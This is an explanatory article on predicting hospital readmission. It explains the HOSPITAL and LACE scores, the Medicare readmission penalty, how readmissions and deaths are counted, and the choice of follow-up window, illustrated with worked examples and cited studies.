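# Predicting hospital readmission: defining, testing and safely using risk scores

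## What a readmission risk score is and why hospitals use one

A readmission risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital soon after going home. Staff or software calculate it from facts already in the patient's record, such as recent blood results and the number of earlier hospital stays. Hospitals use it to decide who gets extra help around discharge. Some scores are short lists of points that a nurse can add up on paper, while others come from machine-learning models that run inside the electronic record.

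An invented patient, a woman of 74, is going home today after six days in hospital with pneumonia. She was admitted through the emergency department. She has heart failure and diabetes but no cancer, and she had two other hospital stays in the past year. Her last blood tests showed a low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) of 11.2 g/dL and a normal sodium of 138 mmol/L. Depending on the hospital, her score is read by a discharge planner (who arranges the move home), a case manager (who follows patients across several services) or the ward team on its round.

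A high score can lead a hospital to offer a patient a transitional care programme, a package of extra support for people leaving hospital. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* (Donzé, John and colleagues, 2023) describes one such programme, tested in a Swiss trial called TARGET-READ. A nurse checked each patient's medication lists for discrepancies, spent 15 minutes teaching the patient about their main diseases, planned a visit to their family doctor within seven days, and telephoned on days 3 and 14. Patients in the comparison group had no standard teaching session, no pre-booked visit and no calls.

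The woman's six days in hospital are her index admission, the stay after which the follow-up period begins. A readmission is a new inpatient stay that begins within a stated number of days after discharge, called the time window, which is most often 30 days. The threshold is the score at which staff flag a patient for the programme.

*Simplification of the HOSPITAL score for predicting 30-day readmissions* (2017) cites earlier research in which doctors and nurses who knew the patients did little better than chance at predicting readmission. They scored 0.50 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The same paper explains why hospitals need to choose patients at all. In a review of 42 trials, programmes to prevent readmission cut the risk by 18% on average, but the most effective ones were also the most complex and labour-intensive, so few wards can offer them to every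 patient.

### The HOSPITAL score, item by item

The HOSPITAL score takes its name from the initials of its items. Donzé, Williams and colleagues tested the original seven-item version on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in the United States, Canada, Israel and Switzerland (*International Validity of the HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, 2016). The simplified version of 2017 has six items and a maximum of 12 points.

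| Item | Points | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 | 1 |
| Cancer diagnosis, or discharge from an oncology ward | 2 | 0 |
| Sodium below 135 mmol/L at discharge | 1 | 0 |
| Unplanned index admission | 1 | 1 |
| Admissions in the previous 12 months: 0–1, 2–5, more than 5 | 0, 2, 5 | 2 |
| Stay of 5 days or more | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 at most | 6 |

The threshold is 5, so she counts as "likely" to return. In the nine-hospital data, 29.6% of discharges scored 5 or more, and 27.2% of those were followed by a readmission within 30 days, compared with 9.2% of discharges that scored below 5.

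None of the items is a treatment target. Donzé and colleagues warn that a transfusion that raises a patient's haemoglobin above 12 would take a point off her score but should not be presumed to lower her risk. Similarly, sending the woman home on day four would have taken two points off her score without making her healthier.

The points also depend on which version of the score a hospital uses. The original version adds a point for any coded procedure and sorts patients into three groups, with potentially avoidable readmission rates of 5.8% for 0–4 points, 11.9% for 5–6 and 22.8% for 7 or more. A CT scan counts as a procedure, so one scan would move this woman from the middle group to the top one. Swiss hospitals, where stays run longer, give the length-of-stay points only from day eight and set the threshold at 4. She would score 4 there, and staff would still flag her. With a normal haemoglobin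 she would score 5 on the 2017 version, which is enough for the programme, but 3 on the Swiss one, which is not enough.

Even a single trial can report its threshold inconsistently. The TARGET-READ investigators enrolled patients with 4 points or more, but a figure caption in their results paper gives the threshold as 5, and the protocol, *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions* (Gouveia, Mancinetti and colleagues, 2023), gives it as 4 in some places and 6 in others. A hospital copying the score from the literature needs to check which points table goes with which threshold.

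### LACE, and the difference between a ranking and a probability

The other widely used point score is the LACE index. In *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) built it from data on 4,812 patients at 11 hospitals in Ontario. They started with 48 variables and kept four.

| Item | Points | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| **L**ength of stay: under 1 day, 1, 2, 3, 4–6, 7–13, 14 or more days | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4 |
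| **A**cute (emergency) admission | 3 | 3 |
| **C**omorbidity, on the Charlson index of chronic illness: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| **E**mergency department visits in the previous six months: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or more | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Total | 19 at most | 11 |

Heart failure counts for 2 points on the Charlson index and uncomplicated diabetes for 1. The table assumes she had one emergency visit in the six months before her admission. Each LACE total corresponds to an expected risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, from 2.0% at 0 points to 43.7% at 19. At 11 points, the risk is 14.4%.

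The HOSPITAL score puts her in a group in which 27% of patients were readmitted, while LACE gives her 14.4%. Both figures could be right. The 27% is an average over everyone who scored 5 to 12 points, in hospitals where 14.5% of all discharges led to a readmission. The 14.4% is for patients with one exact LACE total, in a population where only 8.0% died or had an unplanned readmission. Both scores put her risk well above the typical patient's.

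A risk score can be judged on how well it ranks patients and on whether its probabilities are correct. Ranking ability is called discrimination and is usually measured by the AUROC (or C-statistic), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than one who did not. For potentially avoidable readmissions, the HOSPITAL score had an AUROC of 0.72 in its original form and 0.69 in its simplified form. LACE reached 0.684 in a million Ontario patients. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should return. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change the ranking, but it would make the probabilities badly wrong. A score that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be right overall, but it would not help staff choose between patients.

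Whether a hospital needs a ranking of patients or each patient's probability of readmission depends on how it uses the score. A nurse who can take on the twenty highest-scoring patients each week needs only the ranking. A manager deciding whether a home visit is worth its cost at a given level of risk needs the probability, which must be accurate for that hospital's own patients.

Published claims of good calibration need checking. The 2017 simplification paper calls its calibration excellent because the predicted and observed rates are both 27.2%. But its predictions come from a model fitted to those same patients in two groups, and such a model reproduces the two group averages automatically. LACE had a stricter test, on the half of its patients who were not used to build it. At 11 points, the observed rate in that half was 18.1% against an expected 14.4%, with a margin of error wide enough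 to include both.

LACE is hard to use on the ward because its comorbidity item relies on diagnosis codes that, as Donzé's group points out, are in practice available only after discharge. *Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* (El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2017) reports that a Toronto teaching hospital had to modify the index to run it in real time. Van Walraven and colleagues, who developed LACE, recommended it for research and quality assurance rather than for decisions until it was further validated. Many hospitals still adopted it with a threshold of 10. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reports that this threshold classed 16% of 127,550 patients in Singapore as high risk. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. Gouveia and colleagues note that in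 a 2014 trial that also selected patients by LACE, about 90% counted as high risk, so the score excluded few patients.

### The Medicare penalty

American hospitals have a financial reason to reduce readmissions. Since October 2012, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, has cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lists six conditions and procedures on its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* page: heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement.

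For each of them CMS works out an excess readmission ratio. The top of the fraction is the hospital's risk-adjusted readmission rate, which reflects its actual readmissions; the bottom is the rate to expect for patients like its own. A ratio of 1.08 means 8% more readmissions than expected. CMS then compares the ratio with the median among hospitals that treat a similar share of patients poor enough to have Medicaid as well. The regulation, in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, turns the result into a payment factor:

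$$P = \max\left(0.97,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_c B_c\, N_c\, (R_c - M_c)\, k}{T}\right)$$

For condition $c$, $B_c$ is the hospital's base payment per admission, $N_c$ is the number of admissions, $R_c$ is the excess readmission ratio and $M_c$ is the median of that ratio in the hospital's peer group. $T$ is total base payments for all discharges, and $k$ is a modifier that keeps Medicare's overall savings the same as before peer grouping began.

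Suppose a hospital had 800 heart failure admissions over the data period at $8,000 each, with a ratio of 1.08 against a median of 1.00, and matched the median on everything else. With $k$ at 1, the excess is $512,000. If the hospital's base payments total $200 million, that is a cut of 0.256%. CMS applies this cut to the base payment for every fee-for-service discharge in the year, whatever the patient's illness. The cut cannot exceed 3%.

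Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that Medicare is penalizing 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, in fiscal 2027, up from 2,304, or 78%, the year before. The comparison with a median helps explain why the share is so high. About half of all hospitals are by definition above the median on any one measure, and one bad measure is enough for a penalty. The cuts took effect on October 1, 2026, and are the first to use data from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. They are based on two years of data, down from three.

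This year's payment rule adds a seventh measure, readmissions after sepsis. Hospitals will get confidential reports on it in fiscal 2028 and 2029, and it will count towards payment from fiscal 2030, according to the summary in CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

The programme covers the woman with pneumonia. CMS counts her return if it happens within 30 days, even if she goes to another hospital or comes back with a heart problem. If she had spent the same six days in hospital with a kidney infection, her risk score would be the same, but her return would not affect the penalty. The score and the penalty also measure different events, since the HOSPITAL validation counted only returns to the same hospital and focused on those that looked avoidable.

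### What a wrong score costs a patient

*The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* (Mathys, Bütikofer and colleagues, 2023) followed patients from four Swiss hospitals. Of 924 patients with a known outcome, 122 died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. At the Swiss threshold of 4, the simplified score flagged 311 patients. Based on the published percentages, these included about 70 of the 122, and the other 52 or so scored below the threshold. A hospital that offers its programme only to flagged patients would not have given those 52 a medication check or a phone call.

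The remaining 241 flagged patients neither died nor had an unplanned readmission. Giving them all the TARGET-READ package would take 60 hours of nursing time for the teaching sessions, plus 482 phone calls. Some of them may well have been glad of the help, but discharge nurses have a fixed number of hours, so this time would be taken from other patients. Flagging a patient correctly doesn't guarantee a benefit either. TARGET-READ used the same threshold and found no reduction in readmissions or deaths.

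A low score is easy to misread as meaning that a patient is safe. Among the 613 patients below the threshold, about 8.5% died or returned to hospital, compared with 13.2% of the whole group. Point scores also leave out much that a nurse would notice at the bedside. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a review, points out that LACE omits social support, medication adherence, cognitive status and depression, and that relying on it alone may underestimate risk, especially in older patients.

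Missing data also lower scores. Robinson (2016), in *The HOSPITAL score as a predictor of 30 day readmission*, applied the score at a 507-bed hospital in Illinois and accepted only blood tests from the day of discharge. Just 11% of patients had a haemoglobin result from that day, and the study counted missing results as normal. Only 6% of patients received the point for low haemoglobin, compared with 58% in the nine-hospital data. Missing tests probably explain much of that gap.

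One way round this is to use blood taken on admission, as Mathys and colleagues did. The score ranked patients equally well with admission and discharge values, with an AUROC of 0.66 for both. Length of stay was then the only item not known on admission, and about 15% of patients moved from low to high risk once they passed the eighth day. For everyone else, the nurse could know the risk category on day one and have the whole stay to prepare for discharge.

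## Deciding what counts as a readmission

A readmission rate depends on what the hospital counts. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients alive and follows them for 30 days. In that time, 130 return to the same hospital for an unplanned stay, and another 25 have an unplanned stay at a different hospital. Another 15 come back only for an observation stay, a day or two in a hospital bed while doctors decide whether to admit them, and 30 others die.

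| What the hospital counts | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned returns to the same hospital | 130 | 13% |
| Plus unplanned returns to other hospitals | 155 | 15.5% |
| Plus observation stays | 170 | 17% |
| Plus deaths without a return | 200 | 20% |

Each of these rates is correct for its own definition. But if a hospital uses a score built on the 13% definition and tests it against readmissions counted under the 20% definition, the predictions will look far too low even if the score works as designed.

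### Which stays start the clock

The hospital first has to decide which discharges to follow. Horwitz, Grady and colleagues (2015), in *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Planned Readmissions*, list the criteria for Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure, which covers most diagnoses and is separate from the penalty programme. Patients had to be 65 or older, have traditional Medicare and leave hospital alive. The measure left out stays for medical cancer treatment or mainly psychiatric illness, and patients who left against medical advice or were transferred to another acute hospital.

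A risk score can cover a wider range of patients. In *Development, Validation and Deployment of a Real Time 30 Day Hospital Readmission*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2015) used inpatient stays from Maine's statewide record exchange for all age groups and insurers, excluding stays that ended in death or transfer.

Leaving out transfers makes sense, because a patient who moves from a small hospital to a regional centre has not gone home yet. Leaving out patients who leave against medical advice is easier to defend for a penalty than for a risk score. The hospital had little chance to prepare them for discharge, so penalising it seems unfair. But a nurse still has to decide whether to phone them, and if a model was developed without such patients, its estimates for them are untested.

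Medicare includes hospice patients, who receive comfort care near the end of life, in all its readmission measures, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions For Publicly Reported Outcome and Payment Measures* (2023). Most of its mortality measures exclude patients who enrolled in hospice before the stay or on its first day. In *Can we predict early 7-day readmissions* (2020), Saleh, Makam and colleagues used data from six Texas hospitals and found that discharge to hospice was the strongest predictor of avoiding readmission. Patients discharged to hospice had about a quarter of the odds of readmission. A low readmission risk score can therefore be accurate for a hospice patient even though she is dying.

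### Planned and unplanned returns

Counting every return takes no judgement, but it lumps a patient who comes in for her next round of chemotherapy together with one who comes in with sepsis. Medicare counts returns for any cause as long as they are unplanned. CMS works this out from billing codes, using an algorithm that Horwitz's group developed under contract:

1. Childbirth, organ transplants, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation always count as planned.
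2. For any other return, the software looks for a procedure that doctors commonly schedule, such as a heart valve operation or a spinal fusion. If it finds none, the return is unplanned.
3. If it finds one, it checks the main diagnosis. The return is unplanned if the diagnosis is an acute illness or a complication of care, and planned otherwise.

Horwitz and colleagues then had nurses and doctors read the charts of 634 readmissions at seven hospitals. Their results imply that, of every 1,000 readmissions nationally, the algorithm labels 78 as planned, of which about 40 really are, and misses about 49 planned returns among the other 922. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so a perfect algorithm would lower Medicare's reported rate of 16.0% by only about 0.2 percentage points. The algorithm is therefore accurate enough for comparing hospitals but less suitable for training a risk score.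 Training one requires the right label on each patient, and the algorithm labels more than half of the truly planned returns as unplanned.

The designers accepted some of this error because they cared most about not holding hospitals to account for scheduled care. They put a procedure on the planned list even when experts thought it was as often planned as not. For diagnostic cardiac catheterisation, the most common of these procedures nationally, chart reviewers agreed that the return was planned in only 11 of 44 cases. The team wanted at least 60% of "planned" labels to be right and got 51.6%. The figure rose to 58.7% after revisions, but they measured it on the same charts that had guided the revisions, so it is probably a little too high.

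A later check on 131 Michigan hospitals gave similar results. *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare's Planned Readmissions Measure* (2017) reports that 58% of the returns labelled planned had an admission type of "emergent" or "urgent" on the claim, and 41% included emergency department charges. Version 4.0 of the algorithm, the latest at the time, still used neither signal. A hospital building its own score can identify planned returns more easily by looking up whether it booked the stay.

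If a patient's first return is planned, CMS records no readmission for the index admission, even if an unplanned return follows within the 30 days. CMS reasons that the later return may result from care during the planned stay.

Scheduled returns are far more common in some places than others. *Readmissions at a Public Safety Net Hospital* found that 32% of 153 readmissions at one US hospital were scheduled, compared with 7.8% under Medicare's algorithm. A risk score trained on all returns there would partly predict which patients were scheduled to come back.

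### Which returns could someone have prevented?

Some researchers build scores only for returns that might have been prevented, since those are the ones a programme can reduce. The PAR-Risk (Potentially Avoidable Readmission) score, for example, has 12 items and predicts returns that software called SQLape labels as potentially avoidable. SQLape uses hospital codes to identify returns that were unforeseen at discharge and relate to a condition already known at the time. It does not assess the quality of care. In *External validation of the PAR-Risk Score*, 340 of 5,985 patients at a Swiss teaching hospital (5.7%) had such a return, and the score was poor at ranking patients by risk (AUROC 0.605).

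The alternative is to have doctors judge whether a readmission was preventable. Auerbach, Kripalani and colleagues (2016), in *Preventability and Causes of Readmissions in a National Cohort*, did this for 1,000 general medicine patients at 12 American academic hospitals. Pairs of physicians read the records, an interview with the patient and at least one survey of the patient's own doctors. They rated how likely it was that the readmission was preventable on a six-point scale, and a rating of 4 or more counted as preventable.

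Reviewers judged 269 of the 1,000 readmissions preventable. Their standard for preventability was broad because they had to imagine an ideal health system. If a patient came back because she could not get a follow-up appointment, they were to call the readmission preventable even if no such appointment existed locally. They thought more effort during the index admission might have been enough in only 140 of the 269 cases.

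Across 34 studies published between 1983 and 2009, the share of readmissions judged avoidable ranged from 5% to 79%, with a median of 27.1%. Reviewers in *Avoidable readmission in Hong Kong* judged 40.8% of 603 unplanned readmissions avoidable. Van Walraven, who led the development of LACE, put the share at 16% in Ontario, according to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *New research shows most urgent hospital readmissions are hard to avoid* (2011).

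Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital readmission rates not accurate measure of care quality* reports that urgent readmission rates in the Ontario study ranged from 7.5% to 22.5% across hospitals, while rates of avoidable readmission did not differ significantly. However, the study had 104 avoidable cases across 11 hospitals, so it would have detected only large differences.

The clearest evidence that reviewers themselves contribute to this spread comes from a French study of pneumonia patients, *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*. Four reviewers independently judged whether each of 108 unplanned readmissions was avoidable. All four agreed on only 51, of which they judged 50 unavoidable and one avoidable.

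The researchers then fitted a latent class model, which infers the hidden truth from the pattern of votes. It estimated the avoidable share at 13.9%. It also estimated that one epidemiologist identified 78% of the avoidable returns but called about half of the unavoidable ones avoidable, while another identified only 20% and wrongly called few returns avoidable. A score trained on either one's judgments would partly reproduce that person's tendencies.

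Reviewers agree much better about whether a return was planned than about whether it was avoidable. In Horwitz's validation, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for planned status. Auerbach's group did not calculate agreement between reviewers. Unplanned readmission is therefore the sounder label for training a score, while the avoidable share is a guide to what a programme could achieve. If Auerbach's proportions held for the 155 unplanned returns in the opening example, an ideal health system could prevent about 42, and better work during the index admission could prevent about 22. The first days after discharge probably account for a disproportionate share of these preventable returns, since Graham, Auerbach and colleagues (2018), in *Preventability of Early Versus Late Hospital Readmissions in a National Cohort*, judged early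 returns more often preventable than late ones.

### Observation stays, emergency visits and other hospitals

Medicare's readmission measures don't count observation stays or emergency department visits. To the patient, a night under observation may feel no different from an admission. Whether a return counts can depend on a doctor's decision in the emergency department to admit the patient, and that decision isn't always sound. In Auerbach's study, problems with the decision to admit were the factor most strongly associated with a preventable readmission. If a hospital moves borderline patients from admission to observation, its readmission rate falls even though just as many people come back.

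A separate CMS measure, Excess Days in Acute Care, closes part of this gap. It adds up the time patients spend in emergency departments, observation and unplanned inpatient stays in the 30 days after discharge. CMS then subtracts the days expected at an average hospital with similar patients and reports the difference per 100 discharges. If a hospital's patients average 0.62 days and the expected figure is 0.55, the result is 7 excess days. The measure has covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and CMS (2026) is adding a version for diabetes, starting with payments for fiscal 2029.

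A single hospital's record system usually shows only its own admissions, so it misses returns to other hospitals. CMS can count those returns because Medicare pays the bills wherever its patients go. In the opening example, the hospital would miss 25 of 155 unplanned returns, or 16%. Premier's *Readmission Methodology*, the definition behind a commercial benchmarking tool, counts only returns to the same facility.

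A hospital system can miss many returns if it looks only at its own records. In Horwitz's validation, reviewers could not get the charts for about a fifth of the returns that the algorithm labelled planned, because these had taken place outside the two participating hospital systems. For hospitals with fewer than 300 beds, they could review only 45% of planned returns. Emergency returns are probably missed less often, since patients of small hospitals may well travel for planned surgery.

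If a woman who lives two hours away has her operation in the city and goes to her local hospital when the wound becomes infected, the city hospital's data will show her as not readmitted. A model trained on such data will underestimate the risk for patients who live far away. Missing readmissions can also be more common in some groups of patients than in others.

Researchers use shared data to find returns to other hospitals. Saleh's group used a regional database covering 75 hospitals within 100 miles of Dallas, and Hao's used the Maine exchange. Statewide data can still miss returns in other states, and Maryland's hospital regulator, the Health Services Cost Review Commission, adjusts its hospitals' rates for these. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, had data from all 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals but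 still could not see returns elsewhere.

### One patient, several discharges

A woman goes home on 1 March after treatment for heart failure. She returns to hospital with heart failure from 10 to 14 March and again from 25 to 29 March, and then stays well. Under Medicare's heart failure measure, only the stay that ended on 1 March is an index admission, because the other two began within 30 days of that discharge, and she counts as having one readmission. Under the hospital-wide measure, all three stays are index admissions, and a readmission follows two of them.

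If a patient is discharged three times, staff would calculate a risk score each time, so data that include all three discharges come closest to how the score works in practice. Saleh's group kept only one stay per patient. Alkayali's group kept every discharge, 617,841 from 341,824 patients, but never used the same patient to both train and test a model. Otherwise the model could do well in testing by relying on details specific to patients in its training data.

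When a patient returns to the same hospital on the day of discharge, CMS treats the two stays as one if the condition is the same, and counts the return as a readmission if the condition is different.

### Patients who die before they can return

A patient who dies at home after discharge can no longer be readmitted, so death is a competing event. Researchers handle it in four ways. The choice changes most patients' estimated risk only slightly, but it changes the risk for the sickest patients a lot.

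Suppose the 1,000 discharges include 100 very sick patients. Of these, 30 have an unplanned return to some hospital, 20 die without returning, and 50 do neither. Among the other 900, 125 return and 10 die. Observation stays don't count as returns here.

| How deaths are handled | Estimated risk, sickest 100 | Estimated risk, other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the dead | 30 of 80 = 37.5% | 125 of 890 = 14.0% |
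| Count them as not readmitted | 30 of 100 = 30% | 125 of 900 = 13.9% |
| Combine readmission and death | 50 of 100 = 50% | 135 of 900 = 15.0% |
| Model death as a competing event | 30% readmission, 20% death | 13.9% readmission, 1.1% death |

Saleh and colleagues took the approach in the top row and included only patients who were alive 30 days after discharge, but nobody knows on the day of discharge who those patients will be. The resulting figure is the risk of readmission for someone certain to survive the month, and it overstates the real risk most for the patients least likely to survive.

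The rule also excludes patients who returned to hospital and then died. In the Mayo Clinic data, Alkayali's group lists deaths for 7,226 of the 100,811 discharges that led to a readmission. The group labels these deaths as "before" readmission, which cannot be right for patients who were readmitted, so they presumably occurred within the 30 days. If so, excluding patients who died would have removed 7% of all readmissions, probably including many of the most serious.

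Counting patients who die as not readmitted gives the correct chance of a return, 30%, but it gives a death at home the same label as a full recovery. If 60 of the 100 sickest patients had died and only 10 had returned, their readmission risk would have been 10%, lower than that of the other 900. Staff working down a list of scores would then have passed over the patients most likely to die.

Medicare's separate mortality measures also miss some of these deaths, because their 30-day window starts at admission, while the readmission window starts at discharge. A patient who spends 20 days in hospital and dies at home 15 days later appears in neither count.

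Combining death and readmission into one outcome keeps the sickest patients at the top of the risk ranking. LACE does this, so the 14.4% it gave the woman with pneumonia is her risk of either event. But a nurse who sees 50% cannot tell which event to expect, and the two can call for different help. A patient likely to return may need a medication check, while one likely to die may first need a conversation about what she wants from her remaining care. Auerbach's group found that the odds of reviewers judging a readmission preventable were almost four times as high when seriously ill patients had not had that conversation.

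Modelling death as a competing event gives both numbers. For each day $d$ the model estimates $h_R(d)$, the chance that a patient who is still alive and not yet readmitted returns on that day, and $h_D(d)$, the chance that she dies. The risk of readmission by day $t$ is then

$$F_R(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{t} h_R(d) \prod_{j=1}^{d-1} \bigl(1 - h_R(j) - h_D(j)\bigr)$$

The product is the chance that she has reached day $d$ without being readmitted or dying. For example, in the first half of the month, 20 of the 100 sickest patients return and 15 die, which leaves 65. In the second half, 10 return and 5 die. The formula gives $0.20 + 0.65 \times \tfrac{10}{65} = 0.30$, which matches the 30 patients who returned. A common mistake is to treat patients who died as if they had dropped out of the study and could still be readmitted. That gives $1 - 0.80 \times \tfrac{55}{65}$, or about 32%, and the error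 grows with the number of deaths.

Alkayali and colleagues compared a competing-event model with an ordinary yes-or-no model that counted patients who died as not readmitted. Both had an AUROC of 0.796 on the Mayo data. On a second, public dataset, the competing-event model's AUROC was somewhat higher, at 0.781 against 0.755. Both models estimate the same 30-day chance of return, so the handling of death alone is unlikely to explain that gap. The stronger reason to model death separately is that it also shows staff the patient's risk of dying, which a readmission score alone can hide.

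## Choosing the time window: one week, one month or three months

A hospital has to decide how long after discharge to keep counting returns. Stone and Hoffman (2010), in *Medicare Hospital Readmissions*, a briefing for the US Congress, report that 19.6% of patients with traditional Medicare returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge, 34.0% within 90 days and 56.1% within a year. The window affects how many returns are counted, which patients score highest and what staff can still do for them.

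### Where the 30-day convention comes from

The 30-day window was chosen more for administrative reasons than for medical ones. Willers, Lindqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Readmission After Geriatric Inpatient Care*, reviewed 279 studies of older adults. Of these, 155 used a 30-day window, 44 used 90 days and four used 14 days. None gave a medical reason for choosing 30 days. David Chin, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Davis, searched the literature for evidence supporting the 30-day window and found none, according to The Hospitalist's *Do 30 day readmissions mean anything*.

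In the United States, CMS was publishing 30-day readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia on a public website by 2010, before the window entered the payment rules. The health reform act of that year, which created the Medicare penalties, let the Secretary of Health and Human Services decide the length of the window. The act's text, on the Social Security Administration's *Payment to Hospitals for Inpatient Hospital Services* page, gives 30 days only as an example and requires the window to match the one in the endorsed measure for each condition. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, then set the window at 30 days from discharge. CMS could therefore probably change it without a new act of Congress.

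Cost was another argument for a longer window. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that potentially preventable readmissions cost Medicare $5 billion a year when counted within 7 days of discharge, $8 billion within 15 days and $12 billion within 30. But Stone and Hoffman note that the longer the window, the harder it is to say who should have prevented the readmission.

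### The case for one week

In 2018 Graham and colleagues had pairs of physicians review 822 readmissions at 10 American academic hospitals. The physicians judged 36.2% of returns within 7 days preventable, compared with 23.0% of those on days 8 to 30. They also recorded where someone could best have prevented each return. They chose the hospital for 47.2% of early returns and 25.5% of late ones, an outpatient clinic for 6.6% and 15.2%, and the patient's home for 14.0% and 19.4%.

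These reviewers knew how soon each patient had come back, and a doctor who expects early returns to be the hospital's fault may find fault with them more readily. In an earlier, smaller study, *Preventability of early vs. late readmissions in an academic medical center*, Graham, Dike and colleagues (2017) wrote summaries of 60 early and 60 late returns that left out every clue to the timing. Doctors who read the summaries judged 12 of the early returns (20%) and 6 of the late ones (10%) preventable, a gap that chance alone could produce (p = 0.13). A finer score, which added up preventability ratings for seven possible causes, was slightly higher for the early returns (8.5 against 8.0, p = 0.03). The blinded results point the same way as the larger study, but the evidence is much weaker.

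Discharge staff can also look for a change in mental state in the 24 hours before a patient goes home. In the blinded study, about seven of the 60 patients who came back early had a documented change in that period, compared with none of the 60 who came back late.

The predictors of readmission also change over the month. Graham, Wilker and colleagues (2015), in *Differences between early and late readmissions among patients*, analysed 13,334 admissions at one academic hospital. Patients who had needed the rapid response team, which treats people who suddenly get worse, had 48% higher odds of returning within a week, and patients who left between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. had 24% lower odds. The odds of returning on days 8 to 30 were 61% higher for patients on haemodialysis and 16% higher for those with Medicare or Medicaid and no supplementary cover. Barriers to learning and medicines that indicate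 organ failure were associated with both early and late returns.

Chin's own research measured how much hospitals differ from one another. Chin, Bang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Thirty-Day Hospital Readmissions*, studied Medicare patients with heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia in four states. For a range of intervals after discharge they calculated the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation in readmission risk that lies between hospitals:

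$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Are 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Really a Good Measure of Quality?* (Syrop, 2016) explains that the ICC should be large if hospital practice drives readmissions, because a patient's risk would then depend heavily on which hospital treated her, and small if her own circumstances drive them. Chin's group found that the ICC was highest on the first day after discharge and lowest at seven days. They concluded that community and household factors explain most readmissions after the first week.

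The ICC does not fully support that conclusion, because it does not capture failings that all hospitals share. If every hospital sent patients home without explaining their new medicines, the resulting returns would be equally common everywhere and the ICC would be close to zero, yet better teaching could still prevent those returns. The result is a good argument against penalising hospitals for returns in week four, but weak evidence on whether a phone call in week two would help. Chin told The Hospitalist that he was not proposing seven days as the new standard.

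Late returns are so numerous that they also make up a large share of the preventable ones. In the Mayo Clinic data that Alkayali and colleagues analysed, 46,894 returns came within 7 days and 53,917 on days 8 to 30. If the preventable proportions from Graham's 2018 study held there, about 17,000 of the early returns and 12,400 of the late ones would be preventable. A programme that stopped after a week would then miss about 42% of the preventable returns.

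Readmission rates over short windows depend more on how a hospital records the day of discharge than rates over longer windows do. Willers and colleagues followed 8,071 patients, with an average age of 83.5, discharged from geriatric wards in Stockholm. Excluding admissions dated the same day as the discharge lowered the 14-day rate from 8.0% to 6.7%, a drop of about a sixth, but the 30-day rate only from 12.6% to 11.6%, about a twelfth.

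### The case for three months

Many patients with chronic illness return to hospital after day 30. In Stone and Hoffman's figures, 14.4% of Medicare patients returned for the first time between day 31 and day 90, which is 42% of everyone who returned within 90 days. In the data for a 30-day score, they all count as not readmitted. The Stockholm readmission rate rose from 12.6% at 30 days to 23.2% at 90 days and 33.6% at 180 days.

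The evidence on diabetes is more mixed. *The prevalence and long-term variation of hospital readmission for patients with diabetes*, a study from Tianjin, reports that most patients who returned did so between days 61 and 90, and recommends longer windows for judging quality in China. In the Medicare and Stockholm data, by contrast, returns are most frequent soon after discharge. The later returns in Tianjin may reflect local practice, such as routine admissions for chronic disease, more than the course of diabetes itself.

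Payment arrangements can also decide the window. Doctors at Geisinger Health System, a provider in Pennsylvania, agreed to take no payment for readmissions within 90 days of a non-emergency coronary bypass operation unless the return was clearly unrelated. An organisation offering such a warranty pays for a return on day 60, so it has a reason to predict and prevent it. A hospital concerned only with the Medicare penalty, which covers 30 days, loses nothing if a patient returns on day 31. According to Syrop, Chin's group accept that a window of 30 days or more could suit a policy meant to make hospitals responsible for follow-up care.

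A longer window also includes more returns unrelated to the original illness. Gao, Alam and colleagues (2023) stopped at 90 days for this reason in *Interpretable machine learning models for hospital readmission prediction*. In their data from a teaching hospital in Southeast Asia, 14.3% of patients returned within 30 days and 24.4% within 90.

The daily risk is also lower in the later weeks. In the Medicare figures, about 0.65% of patients returned on an average day in the first month, compared with 0.24% in the next two. If a nurse spread phone calls evenly over 90 days, two-thirds of them would come after the first month, when the risk is lower. A hospital would also have to wait three months to find out whether a 90-day prediction was right.

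### Cumulative risk and landmark risk

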